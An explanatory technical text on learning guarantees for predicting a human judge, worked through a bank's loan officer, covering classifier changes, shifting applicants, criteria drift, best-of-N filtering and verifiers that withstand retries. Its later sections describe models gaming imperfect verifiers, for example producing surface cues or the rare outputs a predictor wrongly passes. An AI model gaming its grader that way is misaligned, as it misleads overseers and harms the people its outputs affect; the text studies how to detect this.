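With pass/fail labels, one way to find the largest difference between a rule's error rates on two groups of n cases is to flip every label in one group and find the rule with the fewest mistakes on both groups combined. Matching a flipped label means getting the original label wrong, so the rule with the fewest mistakes also has the largest difference. If the class shatters all 2n cases, meaning its rules can label them in every possible way, the difference is 100%. Linear rules on ten features can shatter 11 cases, so this can happen with two groups of five. The difference shrinks as the groups grow, but more slowly for richer classes.

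A weak optimiser is especially harmful here. It misses the rule with the largest difference, so the class looks simpler than it is and the bank collects too few judgements. Even with a perfect optimiser, the estimate varies from sample to sample. *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (2011) proves that the estimate is close to the true dimension with high probability, but warns that because of this variation the estimate can't simply replace the true dimension in a bound. The bank could instead use an upper confidence limit for d, and count the chance that the limit is too low as part of δ.

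## When the classifier, the judge or the use changes

A guarantee can stop holding after training even if nobody changes the learned function. The vendor may update the software, different people may apply, or the officer may become stricter. The bank may also start using the predictions to choose between outputs instead of only checking them.

### A new classifier

Suppose the vendor replaces the loan software after the bank has converted its marks into the officer's own decisions and learned an estimate f̂ of the officer's rule f. The bank then predicts a pass wherever f̂ agrees with the new software and a fail everywhere else. These predictions can be wrong only where f̂ and f differ. If the software's answer matches f̂ there, the bank predicts a pass but the officer fails the answer. If it matches f, the bank predicts a fail but the officer passes it. If it matches neither, the bank correctly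 predicts a fail.

When only two answers are possible, the software must match exactly one of f̂ and f whenever they differ. Every mistake in f̂ therefore produces exactly one wrong prediction, whatever the software does. If f̂ had an error of 0.10 with the old software, it has the same error with the new one, provided the mix of applications stays the same, so the bank needs no new judgements.

But the kind of mistake can change. If the old software agreed with the officer wherever f̂ was wrong, all the mistakes were false fails. If the new software agrees with f̂ in those cases, all the mistakes become false passes.

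The officer must also accept exactly one of the two answers to each application. They might instead accept either answer on 15% of applications. A function that predicted every old mark correctly could then be wrong on all of that 15% if the new software gives the opposite answers.

With ten possible scores, the error bound for the old tool does not apply to a new one. Suppose the old tool gives an 8 to a group that makes up 30% of applicants. The officer would give them a 3, and f̂ gives them a 5. The bank correctly predicts that the officer will fail every 8 in this group. If a new tool gives these applicants a 5, the bank predicts that the officer will pass those scores, but the officer fails them all. This group's contribution to the error then rises from zero to 30 percentage points. The officer's marks on the old tool could not have revealed the problem, because each fail showed only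 that the officer would not have given an 8.

The bank can still put an upper limit on the new error by running both tools on recent applications. Predictions stay the same wherever the scores are unchanged, so the new error is at most the old error plus the share of scores that changed. If 4% changed, an error of 0.10 can rise to at most 0.14. If most changed, the bank should test f̂ on fresh marks.

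### New kinds of applications

If no type of application becomes more than W times as common, the error is at most Wε, because the share of each mispredicted type grows by a factor of at most W. In the earlier example, the function is wrong about all self-employed applicants and nobody else, so an advertising campaign that raises their share from 8% to 24% triples the error to 0.24.

A bank that expects such a change can train to a stricter target. To keep the error below 0.10 when W is 3, it needs ε = 0.033, which takes 420 judgements instead of 140 for conjunctions. The actual error is often lower than the bound, since the types that become more common may be ones that the function predicts well.

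No finite W covers a type of application that never arrived before, so the bank has to count such types separately. If they make up 5% of new applications and no other type's share more than doubles, an error of 0.10 can rise to at most 0.25.

The bank can look for these changes without the officer by comparing old and new applications. It should compare combinations of features as well as single ones. Suppose half of applicants have collateral, half have a steady job, and the two are independent, so a quarter have both. If later applicants always have both or neither, and each feature is as common as before, then half have both. Rare combinations are hard to check because their counts vary so much by chance.

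### A judge whose standards move

The officer's standards can change while the applications stay the same. If the officer's new settled verdicts differ from the old ones on a share D of applications, the error can rise from ε to ε + D.

People who grade the outputs of language models often work out their standards as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners who graded a model's outputs as good or bad. The model had to list the entities mentioned in tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another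 twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with previous ones, so those grades looked stable but didn't reflect the participant's real opinion.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and doubt that more time would end it, because people's criteria depended on the outputs they saw. They also warn that replacing the model can shift the criteria again, so a new classifier may also change the judge's criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar behaviour but asks how much of it is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs.

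Researchers can measure drift by having people judge the same item again. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, which participants were not told in advance. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings were so inconsistent that one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points to count as a real change. These results are stronger evidence of noise than of drift in one direction, despite the paper's title.

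Zhang and colleagues also used the repeated idea to interpret an apparent improvement. They had tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher. After subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The improvement may therefore have been drift in the ratings, though the interval does not rule out a real gain.

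The bank can use repeated items, or anchors, in the same way. Suppose it mixes 100 old applications, with the same answers as before, into the officer's new work. Noise changes passes to fails as often as fails to passes. If 12 marks change from pass to fail and only two change the other way, the officer has probably become stricter. Noise alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1.3% of the time. The bank must choose the anchors at random, because if it used only applications that the officer had passed, marks could change only from pass to fail.

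An officer may become stricter about some applicants and more lenient about others without changing their overall approval rate. The bank can detect this by comparing how often the officer makes the same decision on the same application after one week and after several months. If the rate is clearly lower after several months, the officer's standards have probably changed.

Drift during training is harder to fix. If the officer changes their mind about one type of application halfway through, their earlier marks on that type contradict their later ones. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested making everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The bank could do the same, then have the officer re-mark the earliest applications at the end.

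### Using the predictions as a filter

The loan software always gives the same answer to the same application, so rerunning it is pointless. But suppose a language model writes a letter explaining each decision, the officer marks some of the letters pass or fail, and the bank trains a predictor on those marks. The bank could then have the model rewrite each letter until the predictor passes it.

Suppose every letter the model writes about one application is bad, and the predictor wrongly passes each with probability 0.05, independently of the others. In 20 tries, the chance that at least one bad letter passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

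This result depends on the predictor's errors being independent across tries. If the predictor wrongly passes every bad letter for 5% of applications and none for the rest, 20 tries are no more likely to get a bad letter through than one. If the model varies its wording systematically and the predictor wrongly passes exactly one of the 20 versions, a bad letter always gets through. Adding more graders may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

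Usually some of the letters are good. If p is the share of good letters, and the predictor passes 95% of good letters and 5% of bad ones, the share of good letters among those it passes (its precision) is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a good letter after at most N tries equals this precision times the chance that the predictor passes at least one of the N letters.

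| Good letters the model writes | Chance that a letter passes within 20 tries | Bad letters among those passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 5% |
| 20% | 99% | 17% |
| 5% | 86% | 50% |
| 1% | 70% | 84% |
| None | 64% | 100% |

More tries make it more likely that at least one letter passes, but they don't improve precision. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) used an early model of this kind, with easy and hard tasks and a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that with unlimited tries, the share of accepted answers that are correct equals the verifier's precision.

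Outputs that took many tries come mostly from hard cases, so they are more often bad. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a language model that solved maths problems and a program that accepted any solution whose final answer matched the official one. Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from. They rejected 28% when two attempts had been enough to produce an accepted solution, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Since the program compared only final answers, many of the rejected solutions probably reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

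The bank should therefore limit the number of tries, record how many each letter took, and have the officer separately check the letters that took many tries.

### Verifiers that withstand retries

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how to learn a verifier, a function that checks a solution step by step and reports the first wrong step. They define three goals, each requiring different training data.

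Simple verification, the easiest goal, is ordinary PAC learning. The learner is trained on random solutions, each labelled with its first wrong step or as correct, and must be accurate on new solutions from the same distribution. The finite-class formula applies unchanged. For a class of VC dimension d and solutions of up to T steps, the number of solutions needed grows with d log T rather than d, because the verifier makes up to T predictions per solution. The guarantee no longer applies if a language model revises its solution after each rejection, because the verifier could make a mistake on any of the attempts and the revised solutions may not resemble the training data.

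The second goal, trustable verification, requires the verifier to accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one on all but a share ε of problems, however the model found the solution. The learner gets random problems, each with a complete list of correct solutions. It can generate its own wrong examples from these lists, since any step that departs from every listed solution is wrong. This requires a finite set of possible steps. If a list omits a correct solution, the verifier treats that solution as wrong.

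The number of problems needed equals the number of labelled solutions needed for simple verification. A verifier that mishandles a problem makes a mistake on at least one of the examples built from it, so each problem exposes a bad verifier with probability at least ε. If the verifier handles a problem correctly, it won't accept a wrong solution to it, however many times someone retries.

For many problems, nobody could list every correct solution. The third goal therefore gives the learner only one random correct solution per problem and no wrong ones. The verifier must still reject all wrong solutions, but on most problems it may also reject a share η of the correct ones. Balcan and colleagues' algorithm accepts a solution only if every verifier that fits the training data accepts it. Since the true verifier is one of these, the algorithm never accepts a wrong solution. Their proof shows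 that it is enough to have

m ≥ (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

This number grows with |H| instead of ln|H|. The table compares the goals for a class of 59,049 verifiers, the same size as the class of conjunctions, with ε = η = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

| Goal | Training data | Guarantee | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Random solutions with the first wrong step marked | Right on 90% of similar solutions | 140 |
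| Trustable, all correct solutions listed | Random problems with every correct solution | On 90% of problems, accepts all correct solutions and no wrong ones | 140 |
| Trustable, one correct solution shown | Random problems with one random correct solution | Never accepts a wrong solution, and on 90% of problems accepts at least 90% of correct ones | 4.1 million |

No algorithm can avoid this growth for every class. Suppose the solutions to one problem fall into 59,049 equal groups, only one of which is wrong, and each verifier in the class rejects a different group. A correct solution shows only that its own group is acceptable, so it eliminates one verifier. To be sure of never accepting a wrong solution, the learner would have to reject every group it hasn't seen. With about 14,700 examples, a learner that accepts at least half of the correct solutions has at least a one in three chance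 of accepting wrong ones. One example labelled as wrong would have been enough to identify the wrong group.

The number of examples needed falls back to the order of ln|H| if the class is intersection-closed, meaning that for any group of verifiers in the class, the verifier that accepts only what they all accept is also in the class. For example, suppose each verifier allows a different subset of n axioms. There are 2ⁿ verifiers, but the number of examples needed grows only with n, because the learner can collect the axioms that appear in correct solutions.

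All three results assume that the class contains a perfect verifier. For the first two goals, Balcan and colleagues also prove agnostic versions, in which the number of examples grows with the usual 1/ε².

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of a fixed distribution of solutions. An expert reveals the first wrong step after each prediction. Their bounds on the verifier's mistakes hold for any sequence of solutions, even one from a model that adapts to rejections. A verifier that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the initial number of candidates, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining. For 59,049 candidates, that is 15 mistakes. With the same number of candidates, a verifier that must never accept a wrong step may make as many as 59,048 mistakes, all wrong rejections.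 Allowing one wrong acceptance lowers the bound to 343 mistakes in total, and allowing two lowers it to 70.

Balcan and colleagues also show why the expert should label interactions with the learned verifier. In their example, a model behaves well until the verifier rejects a correct step, after which it often proposes a particular wrong step. Records made with a perfect verifier don't contain this behaviour, so a learner trained on them must either reject a large share of correct steps or accept wrong ones at a rate that grows with d. Training on interactions with the learned verifier avoids this extra factor, up to logarithmic terms. The bank's officer should therefore mark both first drafts and letters that the model rewrote after a rejection.

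### Accepted is not the same as correct

The officer may accept an output that is wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who judged language models' answers relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references. A system trained to produce outputs people accept can learn to produce these cues instead of better answers.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the vendor trains the software to agree with f̂ on every application. The bank then predicts a pass every time, and the officer fails at most a share ε of the answers. If f̂ is perfect, the software copies the officer, mistakes included. In the earlier example, the software gets 800 of 1,000 applications right and the officer rejects 80 of its answers. Copying the officer changes those 80 answers and raises acceptance to 100%. Accuracy rises from 80% to 88% if all 80 were wrong, but falls to 72%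 if all 80 were right.

With free text, a small ε gives no such protection. A model trained to get passes could learn to write only letters that the predictor wrongly passes, even if they make up only one in a million of the letters the original model writes.

Training on accepted outputs can also reinforce lucky guesses. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to prefer its accepted solutions to its rejected ones. When they raised the number of attempts per problem from two to 16, the number of training pairs tripled, but the average score on five maths tests fell from 21.7 to 20.7. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses. They also argue that rare solutions make training less stable, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

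If the predicted acceptance rate rises but the officer's own acceptance rate on random outputs doesn't, the system is exploiting the predictor's mistakes. If the officer's acceptance rate also rises but repayments don't improve, the system may be exploiting the officer's mistakes. Repayment records take months to arrive, and because they cover only approved loans, the bank may not learn from them which applicants it wrongly refused.
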